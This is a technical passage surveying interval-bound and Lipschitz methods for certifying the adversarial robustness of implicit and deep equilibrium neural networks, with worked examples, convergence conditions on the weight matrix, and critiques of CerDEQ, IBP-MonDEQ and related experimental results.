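Plain IBP reaches [0, 0.8] × [0, 1.2] at step 6 and stays there. In a linear network, its radii would grow without limit because ρ(|W|) = 5. Here ReLU keeps the lower bounds at zero, so the negative weights no longer raise the upper bounds, and the only positive weight feeds z₁ into z₂ without forming a loop. The box cannot be much smaller because the equilibrium repels the undamped iteration. W stretches every vector by √17, or about 4.1, so nearby states leave any small box at once.

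The embedded network settles much faster than the guaranteed factor of 0.8. That factor covers units that ReLU has switched off, which decay only at the rate 1 − α. Both units are on here, so the radii follow r ← 0.2r + 0.02. The limit is 0.025 in both coordinates, which solves r = Mr + q, where M has rows (−4, 1) and (1, −4) and q = (0.1, 0.1).

The exact radius is |(I − W)⁻¹U|ε, which is 0.0192 for each state. The limiting box is wider for two reasons. First, it treats the two entries of Ux as independent, although they share the same x, which raises the radius to 0.0231. The rest of the increase comes from the loop between the units. A rise in z₁ raises z₂, which then lowers z₁, but both entries of M for this loop are positive, so the bound treats the damping as amplification.

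Müller and colleagues write the layer in damped form, with α = 0.1 inside the ReLU. Multiplying the matrices out replaces W with a matrix whose rows are (0.5, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.5). Its absolute row sums are 0.6 and each step adds 0.01 to the radius, so ordinary IBP on this form also converges to 0.01/0.4 = 0.025. Both the embedded network and the multiplied-out damped layer add 1 − α to αWᵢᵢ before taking absolute values, which lets opposite signs cancel, much as bounding several steps at once does.

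### Convergence without certification

The output z₁ − z₂ has radius 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.05 on the embedded network's box. Its interval, 0.0385 ± 0.05, contains zero, so the verifier cannot certify class 1, even though the iteration converged quickly to a unique, sound and fairly tight box. The true output stays within 0.0385 ± 0.0231, so it is always positive.

Even the smallest box around the equilibria is too loose to prove that the output is positive. Its radius is 5/260 (about 0.0192) in each coordinate, which gives the output a radius of 10/260. The output itself is 1/26, so the lower bound is exactly zero. A box over the states cannot record how they depend together on x. Raising x₁ by t raises z₁ by 6t/26 and lowers z₂ by 4t/26, whereas raising x₂ by t raises z₁ by 4t/26 and z₂ by 6t/26, so most of the effect of x₂ on the output cancels.

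| Method | Radius of z₁, z₂ | Radius of the output | Certifies class 1 for ε below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact set of equilibria | 0.0192, 0.0192 | 0.0231 | 0.083 |
| Smallest box around it | 0.0192, 0.0192 | 0.0385 | 0.050 |
| Embedded network | 0.025, 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.038 |
| Plain IBP | 0.4, 0.6 | 1.0 | none |

Plain IBP certifies no positive radius here, because its box barely shrinks as ε goes to zero. Müller and colleagues consider boxes too imprecise for practical use on such models, and certify this example at ε = 0.05 with zonotopes.

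Jafarpour and colleagues avoid some of the loss of precision at the output by using a relative classifier variable, the vector of differences between the correct logit and each of the others. Gowal and colleagues had already bounded these differences directly from the hidden box in feedforward networks, though Jafarpour and colleagues present the variable as new. This bound proves robustness whenever the separate logit intervals do, and can also prove it in some cases where they don't.

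In the worked layer, suppose the logits are 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂, so their difference is again z₁ − z₂. At ε = 0.02 each state has radius 0.01. The separate logit intervals then have radius 0.03 each, and the sum of these radii, 0.06, exceeds the lead of 0.0385. Bounding the difference directly gives a radius of 0.02, which is small enough for a certificate. This recovers cancellation only in the last layer and does not restore the dependence lost in computing the hidden box.

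### Three conditions on W

Plain IBP, the embedded network and the monDEQ each have a condition that guarantees convergence, and each condition treats the signs of the entries in W differently.

- **Plain IBP** has a unique limit if ρ(|W|) < 1, which ignores all signs.
- **The embedded network** has one if μ(W) < 1 for some weights. The best weights bring μ(W) down to the largest real eigenvalue of M, or as close to it as desired. This condition uses the signs on the diagonal only.
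- **The monDEQ** has a unique equilibrium for each input if the eigenvalues of (W + Wᵀ)/2 are all below 1. Here opposite off-diagonal signs cancel as well.

In the table, each condition holds when the number is below 1.

| W | ρ(\|W\|) | Best μ(W) | Largest eigenvalue of (W + Wᵀ)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single weight −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Rows (−4, −1) and (1, −4) | 5 | −3 | −4 |
| 45° rotation scaled by 0.9 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 0.64 |
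| Rows (0, −2) and (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Rows (0, 10) and (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 5 |

No entry of M exceeds the corresponding entry of |W|, so the condition for plain IBP implies the one for the embedded network. In the last row, the embedded network converges and the monDEQ condition fails only because of how the coordinates are scaled. Whenever the embedded condition holds, some rescaling of the coordinates makes I − W strongly monotone. Once rescaling is allowed, the plain IBP condition is therefore the most restrictive of the three and monotonicity the least.

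The rotation has a positive diagonal, so M = |W| and the embedded network gives no improvement. It gives almost none for a large random orthogonal matrix, because the single diagonal entry in each row contributes little compared with the many others. The method helps only when the diagonal entries are well below zero.

The matrix with rows (0, −2) and (2, 0) shows what lies between the embedded condition and monotonicity. Take the identity as activation, U = I and an input box of radius β in both coordinates. The symmetric part of W is zero, so the monDEQ condition holds with m = 1. There is one equilibrium for each input, and its exact radius is 0.6β in each coordinate. But the radius equations of the embedded network are

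r₁ = 2r₂ + β and r₂ = 2r₁ + β,

and their only solution is r₁ = r₂ = −β. No box solves them, whatever the step size. The true loop gain is −4, which is stabilizing, and M replaces it by +4.

With ReLU activation, clipping at zero can produce a box, but a loose one. For inputs within 0.01 of (1, 0), this layer's equilibria stay within 0.006 of (0.2, 0.4), while the embedded equations have the solution [0, 1.01] × [0, 2.03]. Guaranteeing that a model has a well-defined equilibrium therefore does not guarantee a usable box. Jafarpour and colleagues left applying their method to monDEQs for later work.

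### Tightness when both iterations converge

If ρ(|W|) < 1, both methods have a limiting box. Davydov, Jafarpour and colleagues (2022) state in *Comparative Analysis of Interval Reachability for Robust Implicit and Feedforward Neural Networks* that the embedded network's box is always at least as tight as the other. Their printed proof sets the averaged iteration's step size α* to 1, which is correct only if W has no negative diagonal entry, and in that case the two boxes are identical.

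A short argument proves the claim in every case. Suppose plain IBP maps a box to itself. For any state z in the box and any allowed x, the updated state σ(Wz + Ux + b) is also in the box, and so is every average of the two states. Starting from this box, one averaged step of the embedded network therefore returns the same box or a smaller one inside it, and so do all later steps. If μ(W) < 1, the boxes converge to the embedded network's limit, which lies inside the plain box. The argument does not require ρ(|W|) < 1, and it explains why the embedded box in the worked layer lies inside [0, 0.8] × [0, 1.2].

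Jafarpour and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which both iterations converge. W has rows (−1/4, −1/4) and (3/4, −1/4), U has rows (1/2, 1) and (1, 1/2), and the inputs range over [0, 1/3] × [1, 2]. They also compute a Lipschitz bound, which limits how far the output can move per unit of input change. Their formula is

L = ‖U‖ ‖C‖ / (1 − μ⁺),

where the norms are the largest absolute row sums and C is the output matrix, here the identity. It gives L = 1.5/0.5 = 3.

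| Method | Width of z₁ | Width of z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact range | 0.71 | 1.10 |
| Embedded network | 1.21 | 1.39 |
| Plain IBP | 2.17 | 2.96 |
| Lipschitz bound | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The widths for plain IBP differ from those in the paper, which prints the box [0.0342, 1.7265] × [0, 2.1026]. That box does not solve the plain IBP equations. Substituting it into them gives an upper end of 2.158 for z₁, and each printed value is 0.8 times the result. Since α* = 0.8 in this example, the program may have multiplied by the step size and left out the other term of the average. Solving the equations gives [0, 2.167] × [0, 2.958], so the printed box makes plain IBP's bounds look tighter than they are.

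The Lipschitz formula is also looser than necessary when μ(W) is negative, because it replaces μ with zero. For the worked layer, it gives each state a radius of 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, four times that of the embedded network. A row-by-row argument like the one for the contraction factor allows 1 − μ in the denominator instead, which reduces the radius to 0.1/4 = 0.025. This equals the embedded network's radius, so boxes have no advantage over the tighter Lipschitz bound on that layer.

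Davydov and colleagues prove a more general result in favour of boxes. The smallest box around a function's outputs is never wider, in its widest coordinate, than the local Lipschitz constant times the width of the input box. This follows because the two inputs that attain the ends of an output interval can be no further apart than the width of the input box. But the theorem applies only to the smallest box, which they point out is generally intractable to compute, and not to the embedded network's estimate.

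The choice of which quantity to bound can also determine whether one gets a certificate. In the worked layer, the local Lipschitz constant of the output z₁ − z₂ is 12/26, which gives the exact radius of 0.0231 and a certificate. The smallest box around the hidden states, calculated above, narrowly fails to give one.

### A trained network on MNIST

Jafarpour and colleagues tested the method on a non-Euclidean monotone operator network (NEMON), a type of implicit network that some of them had introduced earlier that year. Training a NEMON keeps μ(W) below a chosen limit, in this case zero. With equal weights, the construction is

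W = T − diag(row sums of |T|),

where T is an arbitrary square matrix. Row i then satisfies Wᵢᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ |Wᵢⱼ| = Tᵢᵢ − |Tᵢᵢ| ≤ 0, so training can adjust T freely without violating the constraint.

The network had 100 hidden units and was trained on MNIST for 15 epochs, with no special measures for robustness. Jafarpour and colleagues then tried to certify the 10,000 test images at a range of radii. (They define the margin to be certified as a maximum over the perturbed inputs, but a certificate requires the minimum.) The run times are averages over ten trials.

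| Method | Seconds for 10,000 images |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | 2.3 |
| Embedded network, separate logits | 9.1 |
| Embedded network, relative classifier variable | 11.3 |
| Plain IBP | 218.1 |

Plain IBP certified no image at any radius tested. The embedded network certified more images than the Lipschitz bound, and adding the relative classifier variable increased the number further. Every method's certified accuracy was well below the network's accuracy under two gradient-based attacks, especially at larger radii. Part of that gap may be real fragility that the attacks missed, so the gap is only an upper limit on how loose the bounds are.

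The constraint on W helps explain why plain IBP failed. It makes every diagonal entry negative and at least as large in magnitude as the rest of its row combined. Plain IBP treats these entries as positive, so the weights that make the network stable widen its boxes. Training did not limit ρ(|W|), so the iteration may not have converged, which would also explain why plain IBP took 24 times as long as the embedded network. The experiment shows that one cannot add plain IBP to an arbitrary well-posed model after training, but it leaves open how well plain IBP works on models trained for it.

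### The comparison with feedforward networks

A feedforward network is a special case of an implicit one. Davydov and colleagues stack the states of all its layers into a vector z, so that W has the layers' weight matrices in blocks above the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Since no unit feeds back to itself, even indirectly, suitable weights η make μ(W) as small as desired. The diagonal is zero, so α* = 1, and the embedded network gives the same box as layer-by-layer IBP. Feedforward and implicit networks can therefore be compared using effectively the same bounding method.

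For that comparison, Davydov and colleagues trained the networks to have good bounds. The loss weighted the ordinary predictions by one quarter and worst-case logit differences by three quarters. These differences came from the embedded network for implicit models and from IBP for feedforward ones. Training used only the ordinary loss for the first ten of the 40 epochs, then gradually raised the perturbation radius to 0.1 and the worst-case weight to its final value over the next ten.

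The implicit networks had 100 hidden units and 89,710 parameters, with μ(W) ≤ 0 as before. The feedforward networks had 93,200 parameters and five hidden layers, which narrowed from 100 units to 25. Davydov and colleagues trained five networks of each kind with the robust loss and five without it. At ε = 0.1 on MNIST, the robustly trained implicit networks averaged 83.13% certified accuracy, compared with 79.26% for the feedforward ones.

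The difference of about four points is modest evidence for implicit networks because it comes from one dataset and one feedforward design. That feedforward network is narrow, and IBP accumulates slack through all five of its hidden layers. A shallower or wider network with the same number of parameters might do better. The paper's broader conclusion, that robustly trained implicit networks are more robust than comparable feedforward ones, needs more evidence than this experiment provides.

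The training itself has a much larger effect. Robust training raised the implicit networks' accuracy under a gradient-based attack at the same radius from 8.04% to 85.84%, but lowered their accuracy on unperturbed images by a few points. The trained networks' true robust accuracy lies between the certified 83.13% and the attacked 85.84%, so on average fewer than three images in a hundred are neither certified by the embedded network's bounds nor successfully attacked. On networks without such training, the same kind of bound had left a wide gap between certified and attacked accuracy.

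## Equilibrium models trained with interval bounds

Plain IBP certified no image on the implicit network that Jafarpour and colleagues had trained with standard training. Two later methods constrain the weights so that the boxes converge, and then train on the bounds. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation* (Wei and Kolter, 2022) introduced the IBP-MonDEQ layer. *CerDEQ* (Li, Wang and Lin, 2022) introduced a model built from similar layers with nearly orthogonal weights. In both, the limiting box is the solution of an equilibrium equation, so the solver that runs the network can also compute its bounds.

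### An equilibrium equation for the two ends

Let W⁺ contain the positive entries of W and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere, and let [p, q] be the box for Ux + b over the allowed inputs. Plain IBP has reached its limit when the lower ends l and upper ends u satisfy

l = σ(W⁺l + W⁻u + p),

u = σ(W⁺u + W⁻l + q).

Li and colleagues call this doubled network the adjoint DEQ. It is the embedded network of Jafarpour and colleagues without the special treatment of the diagonal. Wei and Kolter interpret their version as IBP applied to an infinitely deep network that uses the same weights in every layer. They note that this is unusual, because IBP bounds tend to become unstable as networks get deeper.

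The doubled network has exactly one solution if its weight matrix has spectral norm below 1. The spectral norm ‖A‖₂ is the largest factor by which A stretches the Euclidean length of a vector. ReLU never increases distances, so a spectral norm below 1 makes the doubled update a contraction.

The coordinates (u + l)/√2 and (u − l)/√2 preserve lengths and, like centres and radii, split the doubled matrix into two blocks, W and |W|. The norm is therefore

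max(‖W‖₂, ‖|W|‖₂).

The second term is never smaller than the first, because |Wx| ≤ |W||x| in every coordinate and so ‖Wx‖₂ ≤ ‖|W||x|‖₂. The condition therefore reduces to ‖|W|‖₂ < 1. The 45° rotation scaled by 0.9 fails it, since ‖|W|‖₂ ≈ 1.27.

Li and colleagues prove soundness by induction, much as for the embedded network. If l, u and the true state z all start at zero, z stays between l and u at every step, so the limits of l and u bound z⋆(x), the limit of z.

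### Monotone weights for the doubled network

Wei and Kolter parameterize their layer so that the interval equation always has exactly one solution. According to Li and colleagues, this parameterization requires choosing a margin m before training.

The monDEQ condition shows how monotonicity can give such a guarantee. Applied to the doubled network, it asks for strong monotonicity of I − W and I − |W|, one for each block. The second implies the first, because dᵀWd is at most |d|ᵀ|W||d|. It is therefore enough that

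dᵀ|W|d ≤ (1 − m)‖d‖² for every vector d and some m > 0.

The theory of monDEQs then guarantees a unique pair (l, u), and forward-backward splitting converges to it if the step size α is small enough. The induction above still holds when α ≤ 1, because the extra term (1 − α)z also preserves the order. The pair therefore encloses every equilibrium.

The monotone condition is weaker than the norm condition. For example, if W has rows (0, 1.5) and (0, 0), the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of |W| is 0.75, so the monotone condition holds with m = 0.25, but ‖|W|‖₂ is 1.5, so the norm condition fails. Both conditions imply ρ(|W|) < 1, which is the condition for plain IBP to have a unique limit.

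For a fully connected ReLU layer, the choice among the three conditions does not limit which functions the layer can compute. If ρ(|W|) < 1, some positive rescaling of the hidden coordinates brings ‖|W|‖₂ below 1. ReLU commutes with positive scaling, so adjusting U, b and the output weights to match keeps the function unchanged. In the example, halving the first coordinate turns 1.5 into 0.75. The parameterization can still affect which functions training finds, and CerDEQ's orthogonal weights add a restriction that rescaling cannot remove.

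### Orthogonal weights and a second scaling

The simplest way to satisfy the norm condition is to divide W by ‖|W|‖₂ after each update. Li and colleagues found that training with this kind of scaling left many singular values of W in the last equilibrium layer below a ten-thousandth of the largest. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its principal directions. A layer with such weights barely responds to most directions of its state and behaves as if it had fewer channels.

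CerDEQ therefore pushes the singular values towards each other by replacing W with an approximation to the nearest orthogonal matrix. It uses Björck orthogonalization, which repeats the step

A ← (15/8)A − (5/4)A(AᵀA) + (3/8)A(AᵀA)².

The step does not change the singular vectors, and it maps each singular value s to (15/8)s − (5/4)s³ + (3/8)s⁵. If s starts between 0 and 1, it converges to 1 over repeated steps. The program first divides the m × n matrix W by √(mn) times its largest absolute entry, because the largest singular value of W cannot exceed that product.

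Orthogonality alone does not make the boxes converge. An orthogonal matrix O has ‖O‖₂ = 1, but ‖|O|‖₂ can be as large as √n. The 45° rotation reaches this limit for n = 2, since |O| stretches the vector (1, 1) by √2. For a large random orthogonal matrix, ‖|O|‖₂ is about 80% of √n. CerDEQ therefore divides the orthogonalized weights by √n. Each row of O has n entries and length 1, so its absolute values add up to at most √n before the division and at most 1 after it.

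For the rotation, the result is the threshold case from the linear filter, ρ(|A|) = 1. CerDEQ gets below the threshold by learning a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each channel.

The program stops Björck's method after five steps, which may leave W far from orthogonal. Even if W starts out as an orthogonal 700 × 700 matrix, roughly the size of the last layer in the paper's plot of singular values, its largest entry is typically near 5/√700, so the first scaling shrinks its singular values from 1 to about 1/130. Each Björck step multiplies a small singular value by at most 1.875, so five steps multiply it by at most 23 and leave it below 0.2. In this range, each step multiplies large and small singular values by nearly the same factor. If the program follows the printed procedure, any evening-out of the singular values therefore has to accumulate over many training updates. The convergence guarantee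 still holds, because the weights only end up smaller than the theory assumes.

More importantly, the second scaling almost removes the feedback from the true state. After it, ‖W‖₂ is at most 1/√n. The equilibrium z⋆ differs from the output of a single ordinary layer, σ(Ux + b), by at most ‖Wz⋆‖, which is at most ‖z⋆‖/√n. With n = 700, this is under 4% of the state's length. For a 3×3 convolution with 64 channels, the limit from a similar calculation is 12.5%.

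These limits cast doubt on Li and colleagues' claim that CerDEQ's performance comes partly from the infinite depth of an equilibrium layer. CerDEQ stacks three equilibrium layers for CIFAR-10, and if each is close to an ordinary layer, the model resembles a shallow network being compared with a seven-layer one. Shallowness helps under IBP because there are fewer layers over which slack can accumulate. No ablation sets W to zero to measure how much the feedback contributes.

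### Training through the solution

CerDEQ solves for the equilibrium and for its bounds with Anderson acceleration, which combines several previous iterates to predict the fixed point. The gradient then depends only on the solution, as in any equilibrium model. Write s for the pair (l, u), M for the doubled weight matrix and h for the pair (p, q), so that s = σ(Ms + h). If J is the diagonal matrix with 1 for each active entry and 0 for each inactive one, small changes in the weights and inputs change the solution by

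ds = (I − JM)⁻¹ J(dM s + dh).

The matrix I − JM is invertible because ‖JM‖₂ < 1. Computing the exact gradient requires solving a linear system with this matrix, and CerDEQ normally uses the phantom gradient instead, an approximation that takes less computation.

As with the embedded network, a solver stops slightly short of the exact box. Anderson acceleration can also give negative weights to earlier iterates, so its intermediate boxes might not contain the reachable states. A verifier can check the final box by applying one plain IBP step. If the new box lies inside the old one, the layer maps the old box into itself for every allowed x. The layer then has a fixed point in the old box, which must be z⋆(x) because the fixed point is unique.

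The rest of the training follows Fast-IBP, which Shi and colleagues published in 2021 for ordinary networks. The loss gives weight 0.8 to an upper bound on the worst-case loss over all allowed perturbations and 0.2 to the loss on the unperturbed image. After two epochs of ordinary training, the perturbation radius rises gradually from zero to its target. During this warm-up, the loss has two extra terms. One penalizes boxes that widen from layer to layer, and the other keeps ReLU units from switching off.

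Li and colleagues had to change the recipe's initialization because it would not keep the boxes of an equilibrium layer at a constant width. They assume that ReLU halves the expected width of an interval, as Shi and colleagues had shown for randomly initialized layers. If w is the expected width at equilibrium and δ the expected width of Ux + b, then

w ≤ w/2 + δ/2,

since the absolute row sums of W are at most 1. So w is at most δ. The feedback can double the width, which would be δ/2 without it, although it changes the true state very little. Choosing the entries of U with standard deviation √π/(√2 k), where k is the number of inputs to a unit, makes δ equal to the expected width of the input. In the first five epochs on CIFAR-10, this initialization gave narrower output boxes than the original one.

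CerDEQ also had to change batch normalization, which standardizes each channel using averages over the training data. It applies batch normalization to Ux but not to the equilibrium state, where it uses the biases and the channel factors γ instead.

### Certified error on CIFAR-10

The main experiments use ε = 8/255, which lets each pixel value shift by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Li and colleagues compared CerDEQ with three explicit networks, which have a fixed number of layers, and trained all of them for the same number of epochs. CNN-7 is a plain seven-layer convolutional network with about as many parameters as CerDEQ. Wide-ResNet and ResNeXt are more elaborate designs that do better than plain networks in ordinary training. The figures are percentages, averaged over five trials.

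| Network | Standard error, 70 epochs | Certified error, 70 epochs | Standard error, 200 epochs | Certified error, 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 56.6 | 68.81 | 51.7 | 65.58 |
| Wide-ResNet | 56.7 | 68.79 | 52.0 | 65.91 |
| ResNeXt | 59.3 | 70.62 | 53.7 | 66.91 |
| CerDEQ | 53.4 | 67.21 | 50.3 | 64.98 |

CerDEQ has the lowest error in every column. Its advantage in certified error over CNN-7 shrinks from 1.6 points after 70 epochs to 0.6 after 200, so part of its benefit is faster progress per epoch. But each epoch takes longer. On Tiny ImageNet, its slowest epoch took 877 seconds, compared with 450 for Wide-ResNet and 650 for ResNeXt with Fast-IBP.

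Li and colleagues report a certified error of 64.72% for CerDEQ in their abstract. This is the best of the five 200-epoch trials, which average 64.98%. The paper's appendix compares the best trial with published results for CNN-7, whose certified error fell from 68.44% with the method of Gowal and colleagues in 2018 to 65.03% with Fast-IBP in 2021. The best trial improves on the Fast-IBP result by 0.31 percentage points, but the average improves on it by only 0.05.

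The choice of training settings has a larger effect than either margin. When Li and colleagues separately trained CNN-7 for 200 epochs with CerDEQ's settings, its certified error was 66.75%, more than a percentage point higher than in the main comparison. The evidence therefore supports a small advantage for CerDEQ over CNN-7 under one training recipe, and the comparison includes no results for explicit networks from after 2021.

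Wei and Kolter make the weaker claim that models with IBP-MonDEQ layers reach certified robustness comparable to that of explicit networks of similar size. Li and colleagues give IBP-MonDEQ's certified error on CIFAR-10 as 66.87% after 280 epochs and argue that CerDEQ is better and faster to train. This comparison is their own, and it does not show that orthogonal weights alone account for the 1.9-point difference, because the models also differ in initialization and other training details.

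### Tiny ImageNet

For Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, Li and colleagues added a fourth equilibrium layer and trained for 80 epochs. At ε = 1/255, certified error was 82.16% for CerDEQ and 82.36% for CNN-7. The next table gives the best results at ε = 8/255; the figures for the other models come from an earlier paper. CROWN-IBP is a training method that combines interval bounds with tighter linear bounds.

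| Model and training | Certified error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist net | 94.22% | 88.99% |
| CerDEQ | 94.45% | 87.98% |
| CNN-7 with Fast-IBP | 95.44% | 89.69% |
| CNN-7 with CROWN-IBP | 95.98% | 90.76% |

Li and colleagues describe the gain over CNN-7 as almost 20%, but this is relative. Certified accuracy rises from 4.56% to 5.55%, or by about one image in a hundred. The ℓ∞-dist net has a slightly lower certified error still. Each of its units computes the largest coordinate difference between its input and a weight vector instead of a weighted sum, so the unit's output can never change by more than the largest change in its inputs. The abstract claims a state-of-the-art result only among models with regular convolution and linear layers, which excludes the ℓ∞-dist net. Li and colleagues say that this net needs thousands of epochs to train.

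### What the ablations support

Li and colleagues tested variations of CerDEQ on CIFAR-10 with the 70-epoch schedule. Weight normalization and spectral normalization are common ways to keep an equilibrium model convergent, and here they also had to keep its adjoint convergent.

| Version | Standard error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|
| Weight normalization | 56.34% | 69.84% |
| Spectral normalization | 57.43% | 68.66% |
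| Orthogonalization (CerDEQ) | 53.43% | 67.21% |
| CerDEQ with Jacobian regularization | 53.05% | 67.31% |
| CerDEQ with Anderson acceleration for gradients | 52.84% | 67.53% |

Orthogonalization lowers the certified error by at least 1.4 points compared with the other two normalizations. Without it, the equilibrium model has no clear advantage over the explicit networks, so the equilibrium equation alone does not explain why CerDEQ does better. With spectral normalization, the model's certified error matches CNN-7's 68.81% to within the variation between trials, although Li and colleagues write that both alternatives do worse than the explicit networks.

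Jacobian regularization penalizes the layer's sensitivity to its own state. It barely changed certified error and did not speed up convergence, perhaps because the scaled weights already make the layer insensitive. Replacing the phantom gradient with Anderson acceleration slightly lowered standard error and raised certified error by about as much as it varied between trials.

Orthogonalization does not help every network. It raised the certified error of a CNN-7 trained for 200 epochs from 66.75% to 71.66%, and the standard error from 52.73% to 69.59%. An explicit network has finite bounds without any constraint on its weights, so orthogonalization only restricts them. CerDEQ cannot avoid some constraint, and orthogonalization makes that constraint less harmful.

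Li and colleagues also plotted the width of the boxes against depth. The width grows by orders of magnitude over eight layers of a plain convolutional network but levels off over the iterations of CerDEQ, as the theorem already guarantees. Because CerDEQ repeats one layer, while each layer of the convolutional network can compute something new, the comparison does not show that CerDEQ gets the benefits of depth without the growth in width.

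### How training makes boxes tight

Interval bounds are usually far too wide for a network with ordinary training, but they work well for a network trained with them. Mao, Müller and colleagues explain this in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* using propagation tightness, a measure of how close the box computed layer by layer comes to the smallest possible box. They show that training with interval bound propagation increases tightness and that tightness constrains the signs of the weights.

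The effect appears with just two linear layers. If the input box has radius vector r, the exact output radius is |W₂W₁|r, while IBP gives |W₂||W₁|r. These are equal when, for each input and output, the contributions through the hidden units all have the same sign. Suppose an output depends on one input through two hidden units, with contributions 3 and −2. The total effect is 1, but the IBP radius uses |3| + |−2| = 5. Changing the contributions to 1 and 0 gives the same function with an exact box. Both sets of weights have the same ordinary loss, but the second has a lower worst-case loss when computed from the IBP bounds, so training on the bounds removes unnecessary cancellation.

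Cancellation can also be useful, because many inputs and outputs share the same hidden units. Suppose both matrices are n by n and have no zero entries. The box is then exact for every coordinate only if the signs have the pattern

sign(W₂)ᵢₖ = aᵢbₖ and sign(W₁)ₖⱼ = bₖcⱼ,

where each a, b and c is 1 or −1. Out of 2n² signs, this leaves only 3n − 1 free choices. For n = 100, that means 299 choices for 20,000 weights. Training does not have to reach this extreme, but each step towards it gives up ways of combining features.

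A repeated layer is more restricted because both matrices are the same W. The signs of its entries must all be aᵢaⱼ or all be −aᵢaⱼ, so in either case the n signs aᵢ determine the signs of all n² weights. In the first case, reversing the signs of some coordinates makes every entry of W positive, and every feedback loop is reinforcing. If the signs of U fit the same pattern and ReLU clips nothing, the limiting box is exact. In the second case there is no wrapping, but the slack from the reused input remains, as with the single weight −0.5. The boxes can therefore be perfectly tight only without damping feedback, which monDEQs were designed to allow in any amount.

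CerDEQ's orthogonal weights conflict with this pattern. If W is orthogonal, has no zero entries, and its signs follow the pattern, then |W| must also be orthogonal. That is impossible, because two rows of positive numbers cannot be perpendicular. The boxes of a densely connected CerDEQ layer must therefore wrap, and dividing by √n limits the wrapping but does not remove it. Training can still align signs in U and in the final classifier, which need not be orthogonal.

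The same conflict may help explain the damage from spectral normalization. When ‖|W|‖₂ is at most 1, a matrix with aligned signs can have ‖W‖₂ = 1, but a 700-dimensional orthogonal matrix with random signs must be scaled down to ‖W‖₂ of about 0.05 to satisfy the bound. Strong feedback thus requires aligned signs, and such matrices tend to have one dominant singular value. This would fit the observed loss of rank, though Li and colleagues did not test it.

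### The price in standard accuracy

Li and colleagues attacked their best CIFAR-10 model with a 20-step gradient method at ε = 8/255. Together with the certified error, the result divides the test images into four groups:

| Outcome for the best CerDEQ model | Share of test images |
|---|---|
| Misclassified without any perturbation | 50.0% |
| Misclassified under attack only | 12.1% |
| Neither certified nor successfully attacked | 2.6% |
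| Certified | 35.3% |

Perfect bounds could therefore raise this model's certified accuracy by at most 2.6 points. Most of the certified error consists of images that the network misclassifies even without perturbation. IBP bounds are too loose to be useful on ordinary networks. Training made them nearly tight here, but it also made the network less accurate.

The weight on the unperturbed loss controls part of this trade-off. In the paper's tests, raising it from zero improved standard accuracy, while certified accuracy first rose and then fell. An equilibrium model can have a much lower standard error on CIFAR-10 when it isn't trained for certification. In *Lyapunov-Stable Deep Equilibrium Models*, Chu, Wei and colleagues report a standard error of 12.3% for one that takes its features from a 20-layer residual network. The architectures differ too much to attribute the whole gap to certified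 training, but explicit networks trained with IBP at this radius also have standard errors above 50%.

Chu and colleagues also tested IBP-MonDEQ under attack, and their results differ greatly between datasets. The table gives accuracy without perturbation and under a gradient-based attack at ε = 8/255.

| Dataset | Ordinary DEQ, clean | Ordinary DEQ, attacked | IBP-MonDEQ, clean | IBP-MonDEQ, attacked |
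|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.99% | 45.23% | 99.29% | 94.57% |
| SVHN | 95.37% | 51.22% | 91.06% | 52.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.71% | 11.12% | 80.25% | 23.58% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.23% | 3.10% | 44.78% | 7.04% |

Chu and colleagues conclude that IBP-MonDEQ does not make equilibrium models much more robust on complex images. But their CIFAR-10 row cannot be for the model that Li and colleagues cite. That model's certified error of 66.87% means that at least 33.13% of the images stay correctly classified under every allowed attack, which is more than the 23.58% in the row. The row's clean accuracy of 80.25% is also far above the roughly 50% typical of certified training at this radius. Chu and colleagues probably trained the layer with little or no weight on the bounds at 8/255. The constraint on W ensures that a limiting box exists, but the loss has to make that box narrow enough for a certificate.

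## Certificates from Lipschitz constants, semidefinite programs and random smoothing

A network can be certified without boxes, so it does not have to be trained to make them tight. Lipschitz bounds and semidefinite programs work directly from the equilibrium equation, while random smoothing only requires running the network many times.

### A Lipschitz bound from strong monotonicity

*Estimating Lipschitz Constants of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models* (Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter, 2021) shows that when a monDEQ's input changes, its equilibrium moves by at most ‖U‖₂/m times the Euclidean length of the change. According to *Exploiting Connections between Lipschitz Structures for Certifiably Robust Deep Equilibrium Models* (Havens, Araujo and colleagues, 2023), the original proof followed the iterates of an operator-splitting solver. A shorter proof needs only the equilibrium equation.

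Let z and z′ be the equilibria for inputs x and x′, and write d = z − z′ and e = x − x′. The pre-activations then differ by Wd + Ue. ReLU moves each coordinate in the same direction as its argument and never further, so dᵢ² ≤ dᵢ(Wd + Ue)ᵢ for every i. Adding these up and moving the W term to the left gives

dᵀ(I − W)d ≤ dᵀUe.

Strong monotonicity makes the left side at least m‖d‖², and the right side is at most ‖d‖ ‖U‖₂ ‖e‖. Dividing by m‖d‖ leaves

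‖d‖ ≤ (‖U‖₂/m) ‖e‖.

Depth does not appear in the formula, whereas the usual bounds for feedforward networks get much weaker with every layer. But a large m does not guarantee robustness, because training can enlarge U or the output weights to compensate.

The two-dimensional layer of Müller and colleagues has m = 4 and ‖U‖₂ = √2. If each input varies by up to 0.05, the input change has length at most 0.05√2, or about 0.071. The state therefore moves by at most (√2/4) × 0.071 = 0.025, and the output z₁ − z₂ changes by at most √2 times that, or about 0.035. This is less than the lead of 0.0385, so the bound certifies class 1, which the embedded network's box could not do.

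The symmetric part of I − W is 5I, so the largest valid m is 5, which further lowers the bound on how far the output can move, to 0.028. The exact figure is 0.023. Almost all of the remaining gap comes from enlarging the square of allowed inputs to the disc around it, because over that disc the output can move by 0.0277.

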